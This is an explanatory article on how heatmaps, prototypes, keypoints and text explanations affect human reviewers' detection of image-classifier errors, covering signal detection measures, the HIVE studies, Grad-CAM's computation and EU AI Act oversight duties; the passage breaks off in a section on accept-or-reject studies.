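# Explanation formats for people who review image classifiers: heatmaps, keypoints, text and the detection of errors

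## What is a reviewer shown, and what is the reviewer supposed to find?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories, such as bird species or types of skin lesion. Developers train it on pictures that are already correctly labeled. For each new picture, it computes a score for every category, usually scaled to read as a probability. It returns the category with the highest score as the label, and that score is the classifier's confidence. For a photograph of a small brown bird, the whole output might be "House Wren, 87%".

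Classifiers mislabel some pictures, so a person, called the reviewer, often checks the output before anyone acts on it. Along with the label, designers can show the reviewer a coloured overlay on the picture, a few similar pictures, some marked points, or a sentence of reasons. Researchers call these additions explanations, and the field that builds them explainable AI (XAI). Explanations have other uses, such as teaching people about birds or helping developers repair the program, but they help a reviewer only if they make wrong labels easier to spot.

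A reviewer could accept predictions with high confidence scores and examine those with low ones, but the score comes from the same program whose answer is in doubt. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) compared classifiers' own confidence with a separate score based on where an item lies among the other data points. The separate score was consistently better at identifying trustworthy and suspicious predictions. That result covers data with a low to moderate number of dimensions, so it only suggests caution about confidence scores for photographs. Some users still want to see the score. For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings, and eight of them asked for a display of confidence.

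Merlin is also an example of why review is hard. Its users turn to it because they can't name a bird, and then they have to judge whether the app has named it correctly. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) points out that the app can identify thousands of birds, which most people cannot, though the stakes are generally low.

### One photograph, five displays

Kim and colleagues showed their interviewees a real error in which the Merlin app labelled a photograph of a Marsh Wren "House Wren". A Marsh Wren has a white eyebrow that a House Wren lacks, but the two look similar enough that even experienced birders would make the mistake. The researchers had no access to Merlin's model, so they drew mock explanations to go with the real label. The wren displays below therefore illustrate the formats but not how Merlin works.

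A reviewer who sees only the label isn't shown why the classifier produced it. To catch the error, the reviewer has to identify the bird unaided, or look up the House Wren in a guide and notice that the eyebrow in the image doesn't match.

A heatmap lays colour over the photograph, typically with red on the regions that mattered most to the classifier. Software computes it from the classifier's response to the picture. The reviewer learns where the evidence was, but not how the classifier interpreted it. Red on the head could mean the bill, the eye or the crown. One interviewee understood the wren mistake from the heatmap because the red missed the areas that separate one wren species from another. That interviewee was in the group with the most bird knowledge, and this approach only works for someone who already knows about the eyebrow. "It's just highlighting the bird" was a common remark,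 and ten of the 20 interviewees found the heatmaps too coarse or uninformative.

Comparison images are labelled photographs that the classifier treats as similar to the new one. In the mock-up they all came from the predicted species, so the reviewer would see a row of House Wrens. Some users liked being able to judge the likeness for themselves. However, the display doesn't show which feature the similarity is based on. It also includes no Marsh Wren for comparison, so nothing draws the reviewer's attention to the eyebrow. The interviewee who had made sense of the heatmap worried that examples would "open the door for user error" where species differ only in small details.

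A variant of this format draws boxes around parts of the bird and pairs each box with a prototype, a part of a House Wren photograph that the model has stored. Fourteen of the 20 participants named it as a favourite. Some found particular pairs ambiguous or pointless, such as those showing feet, which distinguish very few species. The interviews recorded what people liked and how they expected to use each display, but did not test whether anyone caught more errors with it.

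*Keypoint Counting Classifiers* (Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2025) replaces the boxes and colours with dots, modelled on the labelled diagrams in bird guides and anatomy textbooks. The classifier marks points on the new photograph, matches them to points on stored reference pictures, and chooses the species with the most matches. For the wren, a reviewer might see dots on the bill, wing and tail, each linked to the same spot on a House Wren. The reviewer can see which parts the program matched and count the matches. However, every match has the same weight, whether the feature is telling or trivial. The display also leaves out unmatched points, so if the eyebrow had no match on any House Wren, the only sign would be a missing dot.

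A text explanation gives reasons in words, such as "House Wren, because of the brown plumage, the barred wings and the slim bill." The mock-up in the Merlin interviews was closer to a list of named features, each scored as evidence for or against the species. The scores confused people, one of whom asked, "Like is 1.7 good?" Reviewers can check words one at a time, and one user would reject a label if the explanation mentioned red feathers on a bird that had none. But text doesn't show where a feature is in the picture, and a feature can be present and still be useless as evidence, since Marsh Wrens also have brown plumage and barred wings.

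Designers can combine formats, but some gaps remain. Wickstrøm and colleagues added automatic text labels to their keypoints so readers don't have to guess which part a dot stands for, and seven of the Merlin users suggested other combinations. *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) collects complaints from earlier studies of heatmaps, prototypes and lists of named features. People felt they had too much to take in, struggled to connect patches of pixels with things that have names, and had few ways to explore further. These displays also show which regions mattered without showing why. A reviewer who wants to know why the answer isn't Marsh Wren gets little help from any of the five formats.

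### A wrong answer or a faulty model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, separated trusting a prediction, which means being willing to act on it, from trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once in use. A reviewer may therefore have to decide whether "House Wren" is right for this photograph, or whether the classifier has a systematic fault that will recur across many photographs. A reviewer who does the second job is an auditor.

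Suppose most House Wren pictures in the training set came from gardens and happen to show a fence, and the classifier has come to depend on the fence. The fence is then a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training pictures but has no real connection with the species. If a Marsh Wren lands on a fence and the classifier returns "House Wren", the reviewer of that prediction should reject it. If a House Wren lands on the fence and gets the same label, the reviewer should accept it because it is correct, but an auditor should be concerned because the classifier relied on the fence and will fail elsewhere. A heatmap with red on the fence would look the same in both cases. So an experiment on reviewing single predictions doesn't settle whether a format helps with auditing, or vice versa.

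Ribeiro and colleagues described a real case of this kind, using text instead of images. Their classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and scored 94% on posts held back from training. The explanation for one post showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. A reviewer who checked only the labels of the test posts, one at a time, would have approved nearly all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed giving auditors a representative selection of predictions, each with its explanation, since nobody can inspect them all.

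### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the classifier used, and plausible to the extent that it looks convincing to a person. The Marsh Wren on the fence shows that an explanation can be one without being the other. If the classifier relied on the fence, a heatmap with red on the fence is faithful, but most people would find it absurd. That absurdity is useful because it warns the reviewer. The sentence about brown plumage, barred wings and a slim bill is plausible, since each feature is in the picture and a birder might well mention it, but in this case it is unfaithful because the fence produced the label.

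An explanation can also be faithful and plausible when the label is wrong. If the classifier relied on plumage and wings, the sentence is accurate even though the bird is a Marsh Wren. Better faithfulness alone therefore won't always expose an error. Faithfulness matters more to the auditor, who is trying to find out what the model depends on.

Plausibility is easy to measure, since researchers can ask people what convinces them. Faithfulness is much harder to measure because, as Kim, Meister and colleagues point out in *HIVE* (2022), nobody has ground truth about which image regions were responsible for a prediction. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting a region and measuring the effect. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that a completely faithful explanation would often have to be a full description of the model. They settled for local fidelity, which requires the explanation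 to match the model's behaviour on inputs close to the one in question. For the wren, those inputs are slightly altered versions of the same photograph. If someone painted out the fence or blurred the eyebrow, a locally faithful explanation would correctly indicate which edit changes the score.

Some Merlin users raised the problem unprompted. One said that example photographs felt like "cheating interpretability" unless the app actually reached its answers by grouping similar pictures. Another feared that a convincing explanation of a wrong label would harm people learning to identify birds, because they would be more likely to believe the label.

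### Why a reviewer accepts a wrong label

Overreliance means accepting a model's prediction when it is wrong, whatever the cause. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. A Merlin user shows this bias by trusting the answer "House Wren" because the app can identify thousands of species, and this can happen even when the app shows no explanation. Another possible cause is confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for an answer that has already been proposed. A user with this bias looks at the row of House Wrens, sees the same brown back, and attributes the pale stripe above the eye to the light.

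Researchers don't always distinguish confirmation bias from automation bias. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues tested four explanation methods on bird photographs, with 50 online workers for each. Participants judged between 53.6% and 67.2% of the wrong predictions to be correct, depending on the method, and the researchers attributed this to confirmation bias. Three years later, Wickstrøm and colleagues saw a similar pattern and used both names for it in the same paper. The choice of name matters because a designer who blames confirmation bias will rework the explanation, while one who blames automation bias may do better to change how the label appears or how reviewers train. The *HIVE* percentages are best read as a measure of overreliance, without assigning it to either bias, because participants always saw an explanation and never saw the species names, so there was no label-only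 condition for comparison.

Cognitive load, the demand that a task and its display place on working memory, can also hinder the reviewer. ProtoPNet, one of the bird classifiers in *HIVE*, supports a single prediction with ten prototypes, each with its source picture, a heatmap, a similarity score and a weight. *HIVE* hid most of that detail from participants.

### The legal duty to oversee

Human review is supposed to catch errors that could injure people or violate their rights, so oversight bodies care whether reviewers find them. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, and to interpret that output correctly. The article mentions interpretation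 tools as an aid but doesn't specify a format. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the Annex III date from 2 August 2026.

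How to comply is less clear than when to comply. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. *AI CHAOS!* (Khadar, Cecil and colleagues, 2026), a workshop proposal by researchers on human oversight, says that well-defined methods for putting the requirement into practice are still lacking. It also warns that badly designed oversight can lead people to believe that someone is properly monitoring a system when nobody is.

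## How can error detection by reviewers be measured?

Accuracy is a misleading measure of error detection when correct predictions far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who accepts every label catches no errors but is still right about 900 images, an accuracy of 90%. The problem grows as classifiers improve. If the classifier made only ten errors, the same reviewer would score 99%.

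### Hits and false alarms

Error detection can be measured with two rates, one for wrong predictions and one for correct predictions. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong predictions that the reviewer flags as wrong. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct predictions that the reviewer flags as wrong. A reviewer who accepts every prediction has an H and an F of 0, and one who rejects every prediction has an H and an F of 1. Neither distinguishes wrong predictions from correct ones, which would require H to be higher than F. A study that reports only H therefore can't show whether reviewers can make this distinction.

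Balanced accuracy combines the two rates by averaging H and 1 − F. A reviewer who accepts everything scores 50%, as does one who rejects everything. The table compares two hypothetical reviewers of the same 1,000 images with one who accepts everything.

| | Accepts everything | Reviewer one | Reviewer two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions flagged, of 100 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Correct predictions flagged, of 900 | 0 | 90 | 225 |
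| H | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| F | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 87% | 75.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% | 77.5% |
| Sensitivity (d') | undefined | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| Criterion (c) | undefined | 0.51 | −0.08 |

Both invented reviewers score lower on plain accuracy than the one who does nothing. Balanced accuracy corrects that and puts reviewer two slightly ahead. But reviewer two might simply be more willing to reject, without being any better at detecting errors.

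### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, separates those two possibilities. It assumes that the reviewer feels some level of suspicion about every prediction. These levels form one bell curve for correct predictions and another, with a higher average, for wrong predictions. The curves overlap because a correct label can sometimes look more suspicious than a wrong one. The reviewer sets a cut-off and flags every prediction whose level of suspicion is above it.

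Sensitivity, or d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it for the basic version of the theory. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages. Nobody can observe the impressions themselves, so researchers work back from H and F using a function called z. It turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve: z(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the centre, that has a share p of the curve to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. The formulas are:

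d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

For reviewer one, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, which gives a d' of about 1.53 and a c of about 0.51. The same steps give reviewer two a d' of about 1.52 and a c of about −0.08. The two reviewers distinguish errors from correct predictions about equally well, but reviewer one leans towards accepting the model's predictions, while reviewer two has little bias either way.

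Reviewer two catches 20 more errors but raises 135 more false alarms, nearly seven for each extra catch. That may be worthwhile for skin lesions but not for garden birds. The best criterion depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, whereas a higher d' is useful however the two are weighted. A manager can also shift c without a heatmap, by giving an instruction such as "if in doubt, reject". Raising d' requires something that helps people separate wrong predictions from correct ones, which is what an explanation is supposed to do.

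The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This often happens when each person sees only a few errors. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common adjustment that adds 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total. With this adjustment, a reviewer who judges five wrong and five correct predictions without a mistake gets a d' of about 2.8, the highest score possible on that test. The adjustment can also mislead when the numbers of wrong and correct predictions differ. It gives the reviewer who accepts all 1,000 labels a d' of about 0.68, although that reviewer does not distinguish wrong labels from correct ones at all.

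Real impressions may not follow two bell curves of equal width either. For explanations in recommender systems, *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses A', a measure of sensitivity that does not assume bell curves, and a matching index of bias. Whichever measure researchers choose, they should also publish H and F so that others can repeat the calculations.

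### Signal detection in studies of oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed this framework for people who oversee AI. They argued that oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and that features of the task, the system and the person can affect either sensitivity or response bias, their term for the tendency that c captures. They also applied the framework to unfair outputs, where someone has to choose a standard of fairness before hits can be counted. Their argument is theoretical, but experiments have begun to use the same tools. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. What they learned beforehand and how the information was displayed both affected their error detection.

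*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that accuracy can hide a shift in bias. In its experiment, 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, while others had help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups, but c did. People who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Their c was lower than that of people who worked alone, by 0.19 with only a recommendation and by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift.

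Here, c measures how willing people were to report a theme, not how willing they were to accept the AI's answer, so the shift in c doesn't measure overreliance. Each person solved only 20 puzzles, ten of them for training, so the test could have missed a modest difference in d'. Still, the study would have found no effect if it had reported only accuracy.

The false-alarm rate can also change while the hit rate stays nearly constant. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used large language models, not people, as reviewers. Five models checked restaurant recommendations that came either with no account of how an assistant had reached them or with increasingly detailed claims of careful checking. The models were always shown the evidence against each wrong recommendation. The hit rate stayed between 99.3% and 100%, but in the most susceptible model the false-alarm rate rose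 from 58% to 96% as the claims grew more detailed. Two of the five models barely changed.

Those figures can't be applied to human reviewers, but one of the study's measures could be. Chen and colleagues recorded whether a reviewer that rejected a wrong recommendation also named the requirement it violated, and called this a right-reason hit. About 98% of the catches were right-reason hits. In bird review, an ordinary hit rate would give equal credit to a person who rejects "House Wren" because the photograph is blurry and one who notices the white eyebrow, although only the second is likely to catch the next Marsh Wren labeled as a House Wren.

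### Four tasks and what they can show

Experimenters collect data for these formulas with several kinds of task. The task closest to a reviewer's job is accepting or rejecting one prediction at a time, which gives H and F directly. To measure what an explanation adds, a study also needs a group that sees the label without the explanation. If half of the predictions in a study are wrong, experimenters have plenty of errors to analyse, but participants may be more alert than they would be if one in ten were wrong.

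In another design, people choose among several explained predictions. A participant might see the wren photograph with four heatmaps, one for each of four candidate species, and pick the one that belongs to the right species. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and a habit of accepting the model's answer can't affect the score because no single answer is presented as the model's. The task tests whether explanations for right answers look different from those for wrong ones, but not whether a reviewer would spot an error unaided, since the right answer is always among the options.

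Researchers can also ask people to predict the model's output. This tests whether an explanation helps people understand the model, but not whether they can tell when it is wrong. For example, someone who has learned that the classifier relies on fences can correctly predict that it will label a bird on a fence "House Wren" without knowing the bird's species. The task is therefore better suited to studying auditing, including whether people can learn patterns in a model's behavior over many images.

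Joint human-AI accuracy measures how many final answers are right after a person has reviewed the classifier's work. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat error detection as a less demanding goal than synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either alone. Joint accuracy is the natural test for synergy, but it measures error detection only indirectly because it also depends on what happens after the reviewer flags an answer.

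For the two invented reviewers, final accuracy depends heavily on who corrects the flagged images. If every flagged image goes to an expert who always finds the right label, reviewer one leaves 40 errors and reviewer two leaves 20. Final accuracy is then 96% for reviewer one, with 150 expert checks, and 98% for reviewer two, with 305. If the reviewers instead replace each flagged label themselves, every false alarm turns a correct label into a wrong one. Even if they fix every error they flag, final accuracy is 87% for reviewer one and 75.5% for reviewer two. Both fall below the 90% that the classifier achieves alone, although neither reviewer's d' has changed.

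### HIVE: four explanation methods, two tests

Kim and colleagues built *HIVE* to compare different kinds of visual explanation on the same tests, which to their knowledge nobody had done before for image classifiers. They tested four methods. GradCAM draws a heatmap for an already trained classifier. BagNet is a classifier that scores small regions of the image and adds up the scores, and its heatmap shows those scores. ProtoPNet matches parts of the image to prototypes. ProtoTree uses prototypes in a series of yes-or-no questions about whether a part is present, and the answers determine the class.

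All four methods explained predictions on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. GradCAM and BagNet also explained predictions on ImageNet, a broader collection of objects and scenes. The bird classifiers classified between 74.2% and 81.7% of test images correctly, so participants had real errors to find.

The project comprised 19 studies of 50 people each, 950 in all, recruited through the online work site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each study covered one method and one task. As the supplementary material for *HIVE* describes, participants lived in the United States and had completed more than 1,000 jobs on the site, with an approval rate of at least 98%. On average, their knowledge of machine learning fell between having heard of it and knowing the basics. The average session length ranged from 6.6 minutes with BagNet to 13.6 with ProtoPNet.

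Participants read a plain description of the method and saw one correct and one incorrect example before they began. In the bird studies, the researchers replaced species names with labels such as "class 1" so that participants had to rely on the explanation rather than their knowledge of birds. Kim and colleagues compared the results with random guessing because a group without explanations would have had nothing to judge by.

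#### The agreement task

Participants saw ten images in random order, five with correct predictions and five with wrong ones, each with its explanation. They rated each prediction on a four-point scale from confident it was incorrect to confident it was correct. Kim and colleagues reported how often people judged correct and wrong predictions accurately. The table restates their results as hit and false-alarm rates and adds d' and c, calculated from the group averages. The d' and c values are rough, since calculating them for each person and then averaging could give different results.

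| Method and images | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 32.8% | 27.6% | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| BagNet, birds | 42.4% | 24.4% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 46.4% | 26.8% | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 37.2% | 34.0% | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| GradCAM, ImageNet | 44.8% | 29.2% | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 35.6% | 34.0% | 0.04 | 0.39 |

In every row, people missed more than half of the errors and tended to accept predictions. Kim and colleagues emphasised this tendency, but the low sensitivity is at least as serious. The people who saw GradCAM heatmaps of birds had a d' of 0.15. With a neutral cut-off, they would still have caught only about 53% of errors while rejecting about 47% of correct predictions, so telling them to be more sceptical would not have solved much.

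Accuracy also varied widely between participants. For wrong ProtoPNet predictions, the standard deviation was 35.9 percentage points. With five judgements per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 22 points if everyone were equally able and every image equally hard. Some participants must therefore have been considerably better than others, or some of the ten image sets considerably harder.

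In another version, GradCAM and BagNet users also saw three example images from the predicted class. With GradCAM on birds, the hit rate rose only from 32.8% to 36.8%, while the false-alarm rate fell from 27.6% to 16.8%. Discrimination improved, with d' rising from about 0.15 to about 0.62, but mostly because users accepted more correct predictions. With GradCAM on ImageNet, the hit rate fell from 44.8% to 43.6%. Overall accuracy rose in both cases, so anyone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the examples had exposed many more errors.

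#### The distinction task

Here participants saw four explanations for the same image, each for a different class, and chose the one for the correct class. The explanations were for the classifier's four highest-scoring classes when it was right, and for its top three and the true class when it was wrong.

With GradCAM on birds, people chose correctly for 71.2% of the images that the classifier got right and 26.4% of those it got wrong, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing. For BagNet, the figures were 45.6% and 32.0%. ProtoPNet users scored 54.5% and ProtoTree users 33.8%, but they saw only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so their results don't show how well people detect errors. The researchers also cut the ProtoPNet test to four images because its explanations took so long to read.

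GradCAM and BagNet users also tried to identify the class the model had predicted from the same heatmaps. On misclassified birds, 53.6% of answers for GradCAM were right, twice the share that identified the true species. So people could often tell what the model had predicted without being able to tell that it was wrong. BagNet users identified the prediction for only 50.4% of correctly classified birds and 30.0% of misclassified ones, even though it is the class with the most red in its heatmap. This suggests that the heatmaps looked too much alike.

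Showing people the class names did not help in Kim and colleagues' ImageNet test, where accuracy with GradCAM on correctly classified images fell from 51.2% to 49.2%. They suspected that names draw people towards heatmaps that neatly cover the named object. Neat coverage was generally a poor guide, since automatic scores for it were barely related to people's answers.

Participants got 86.5% right on a practice decision tree about fruit, so ProtoTree's weak results did not come from confusion about how such trees work. But their ratings of how similar two image parts looked barely correlated with the model's similarity scores (0.06). When another group marked the first step they disagreed with in the model's chain of questions, they told right predictions from wrong ones 52.8% of the time, no better than chance.

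#### How far the results reach

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that *HIVE* treats prototype methods unfairly because people's fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable, some prototypes make no sense on their own, and *HIVE* hid the activation values and sorted the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these models work. The complaint about hidden values is fair, since *HIVE* tested simplified displays and its figures for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree apply to those displays. The complaint about ratings applies mainly to the similarity scores, because the results in the table depend only on which side of the scale's midpoint a person chose. These objections do not account for the poor GradCAM results, because the heatmaps needed far less simplification.

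Kim and colleagues acknowledged that 50 people per study is a small sample and that the set-up was far from real use. They wanted tests with domain experts, such as birders choosing a method for their own work. Their own participants had neither bird names nor bird expertise to draw on. The results show that the explanations alone gave these participants little information about errors, but a birder who can combine a heatmap with knowledge of features such as a bird's eyebrows might learn more from it.

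### Why ratings can't replace these measures

Asking people whether they trust or like an explanation is much easier than measuring whether they detect errors, but *HIVE* shows that people can overrate their own understanding. Participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.7 on average after the introduction and 3.8 after the task, where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. When they learned how they had scored, the average fell to 3.5. In the agreement study with GradCAM on ImageNet, it fell from 3.9 to 3.0. Several participants were disappointed with their scores, including one who wrote, "I thought I would do a bit better!", and nobody reported having done better than expected.

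Preferences were no better as a guide to error detection. Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for people to choose it over one with explanations. On average, participants wanted 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for a low-risk use such as bird identification and 10.9 points more for a high-risk one such as autonomous driving. In the high-risk case, they would have accepted 109 more errors per 1,000 predictions to keep explanations that had hardly helped them recognise errors.

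Another problem with trust ratings is that they rise when people accept more predictions, whether right or wrong. A display that makes right and wrong labels equally convincing will raise trust ratings but leave d' at zero. People using GradCAM on bird images gave correct predictions an average confidence of 2.9 out of 4 and wrong ones 2.8. Designers can still learn from ratings whether anyone will be willing to use a display, as they did from the interviews with Merlin users.

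Some newer studies of visual explanations still do not measure error detection. In *ProDG* (2026), which presents a method for generating prototypes, people rated how closely a prototype resembled the image on a five-point scale. They also chose between an explanation built from the model's strongest classes and one built from random classes. That choice has right and wrong answers, which is an improvement on ratings, but telling a relevant explanation from a random one is much easier than telling a House Wren explanation from a Marsh Wren one. Even on this easier task, people were less accurate on birds.

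*SketchXplain* (2026) tested how quickly people can take in an explanation. Participants completed 72 trials on facial expressions, with displays that lasted at most a sixth of a second. The study measured how well they recalled the facial features involved and how closely their answers agreed with the AI's. Agreement is a sensible measure of how well a display communicates, but it would be misleading as a measure of review, because participants who agreed with the AI when it had misread a face would score well despite overrelying on it.

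## Do heatmaps help reviewers catch wrong predictions?

On the evidence so far, heatmaps rarely help people catch wrong predictions. In several experiments they made people more willing to accept a label, and any gains came mostly from fewer false alarms. The way software computes heatmaps partly explains these results. Most of the experiments used a method called Grad-CAM.

### How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

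*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a heatmap method that works with a wide range of convolutional neural networks, a common type of image classifier, without changing or retraining them. These networks process a picture in layers, and each layer produces a set of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers that are high wherever the picture contains the pattern the channel responds to. In the last convolutional layer, those patterns can be as complex as parts of an object, and the grid still shows roughly where each part is.

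Suppose the network has labelled a photograph "House Wren". Call its raw score for that class y, and call the number in row i and column j of channel k Aₖ(i, j). The software first calculates how fast y would change if each of those numbers rose slightly. These rates of change are the gradients. It then averages the gradients over all Z cells of a channel, which gives the channel a single weight:

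αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

A positive weight means that more of the channel's pattern would raise the House Wren score, and a negative weight means that it would lower the score. Next, the software multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces every negative total with zero:

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

This produces a grid as coarse as the channels, which is 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used as examples. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolating between neighbouring cells, and adds colour. The enlargement creates the smooth blobs on the heatmap, which contain no finer detail than the grid.

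Here is the arithmetic for an invented network with two channels of four cells each.

| Cell | Channel one (weight 0.5) | Channel two (weight −0.4) | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 3 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −0.8 | 0 |

Only the top-left corner of the photograph would turn red.

### Where the evidence was, but not what it was

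Adding up the channels discards information that a reviewer needs. The top-left cell scores 2.0 because channel one has a value of 4 there and a weight of 0.5. A different channel with a value of 2 and a weight of 1 would also give 2.0, even if channel one responds to barred brown feathers and the other channel to wooden fences.

Selvaraju and colleagues found that their heatmap for "tiger cat" covers the cat but is too coarse to make clear why the network predicted that particular label. The heatmap has 14 columns, so on a photograph 224 pixels wide each column covers 16 pixels, and a small bird's eyebrow could easily share a cell with its eye and crown. Their remedy, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the heatmap by a second, finer map of influential pixels. This brings out details such as the cat's stripes, but the reviewer still has to infer how the network used them.

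Setting negative totals to zero also hides evidence against a class. In the invented example, both bottom cells contain evidence against House Wren, but they look as blank as the top-right cell, which contains no evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because these probably belong to other categories, and because maps that kept them sometimes highlighted other objects too. But evidence for another category is the most useful kind for someone checking a label. If the Marsh Wren's white eyebrow lowered the House Wren score, a standard heatmap could leave the eyebrow uncoloured. Selvaraju and colleagues also proposed a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients to mark regions that count against a class.

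Selvaraju and colleagues also tested their maps on people, but not for error detection. In one test, 54 online workers compared two classifiers by looking at a map from each, and rated their relative reliability on a scale from −2 to 2. With Guided Grad-CAM, they gave the more accurate classifier an average advantage of 1.27, against 1.00 with an older method. The test included only pictures that both classifiers had labelled correctly, so there were no errors to find. When Selvaraju and colleagues looked at misclassified pictures, they remarked that with Grad-CAM "these mistakes seem justifiable". That helps a developer who wants to understand a failure, but a reviewer who finds a mistake justifiable may well approve it.

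### Sixty-eight user studies

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of heatmaps from 52 publications, found through a literature search in February 2024. Of the 68 studies, 57.4% used Grad-CAM and at least 61.8% tested lay people. Forty-seven studies compared heatmaps with giving no explanation. Of these, 55.3% found that heatmaps improved people's performance, 29.8% found that they worsened it, and 70.2% found no effect, with some studies reporting more than one of these results.

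The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report several outcomes. For example, a study that found a large overall benefit and a small negative effect in one condition counts once under each heading. The percentages therefore show how often each outcome was reported but not how large it was, and Müller warns against reading too much into them.

The quality of the studies is another reason for caution. Only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis, including those that only said in words whether a difference was significant. Müller deliberately included weak studies to cover a wide range of conditions. Some of the null effects may come from samples too small to reveal a difference, and some of the benefits may be due to chance.

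Müller makes sense of the results by separating them by task. In tasks about the AI, such as predicting its label or judging whether it relies on the wrong feature, heatmaps helped mostly when the AI was wrong. In tasks about the image, such as deciding whether an X-ray shows a disease, heatmaps helped mostly when the AI was right, and they helped less often overall. In a medical study by Sayres and colleagues, for instance, heatmaps improved doctors' accuracy when the disease was present but led them to diagnose it in healthy patients.

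Yang and colleagues suggested that heatmaps help in tasks about the AI because people tend to assume that a picture they find easy is also easy for the classifier. A heatmap on the wrong part of a familiar object can correct that assumption, but only when the error comes from using the wrong part of the picture. If a bird is sitting on a fence, for example, a heatmap on the fence can reveal that the classifier didn't use the bird. But if the classifier has confused two similar species, the heatmap covers the bird whether the label is right or wrong. Müller suspects that this is why three of the studies, including *HIVE*, found no benefit for misclassified pictures.

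A reviewer's job belongs partly to both groups, because one click answers both "Is this a House Wren?", a question about the image, and "Is the classifier wrong here?", a question about the AI. Müller concedes that the boundary between the groups is thin and that two of the experiments have the same structure but fall into different groups. The pattern therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that heatmaps should help reviewers catch errors that come from the classifier relying on the wrong part of the picture, and be of little use or do harm when the classes look alike.

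The quality of the heatmap had surprisingly little effect on performance. When Chu, Roy and Andreas asked people to estimate age from photographs of faces, people were as accurate with distorted heatmaps as with normal ones. Maehigashi and colleagues found that well-placed heatmaps led people to agree with the AI whether or not it was correct.

Heatmaps also did worse than the alternative in 76% of the 25 studies that compared them with extended versions or other types of explanation. Müller points out that researchers often designed these comparisons to promote a new method, so the true gap is probably smaller.

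### Accepting or rejecting a label

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested people on almost exactly the task a reviewer does. Participants saw a picture, the classifier's label and its confidence score, and answered yes or no to a question such as "Is this a balloon?" The classifier, ResNet-34, labelled 73.31% of ImageNet pictures correctly. This was modest even for the time, since a classifier in a study from the year before reached 78.67%.

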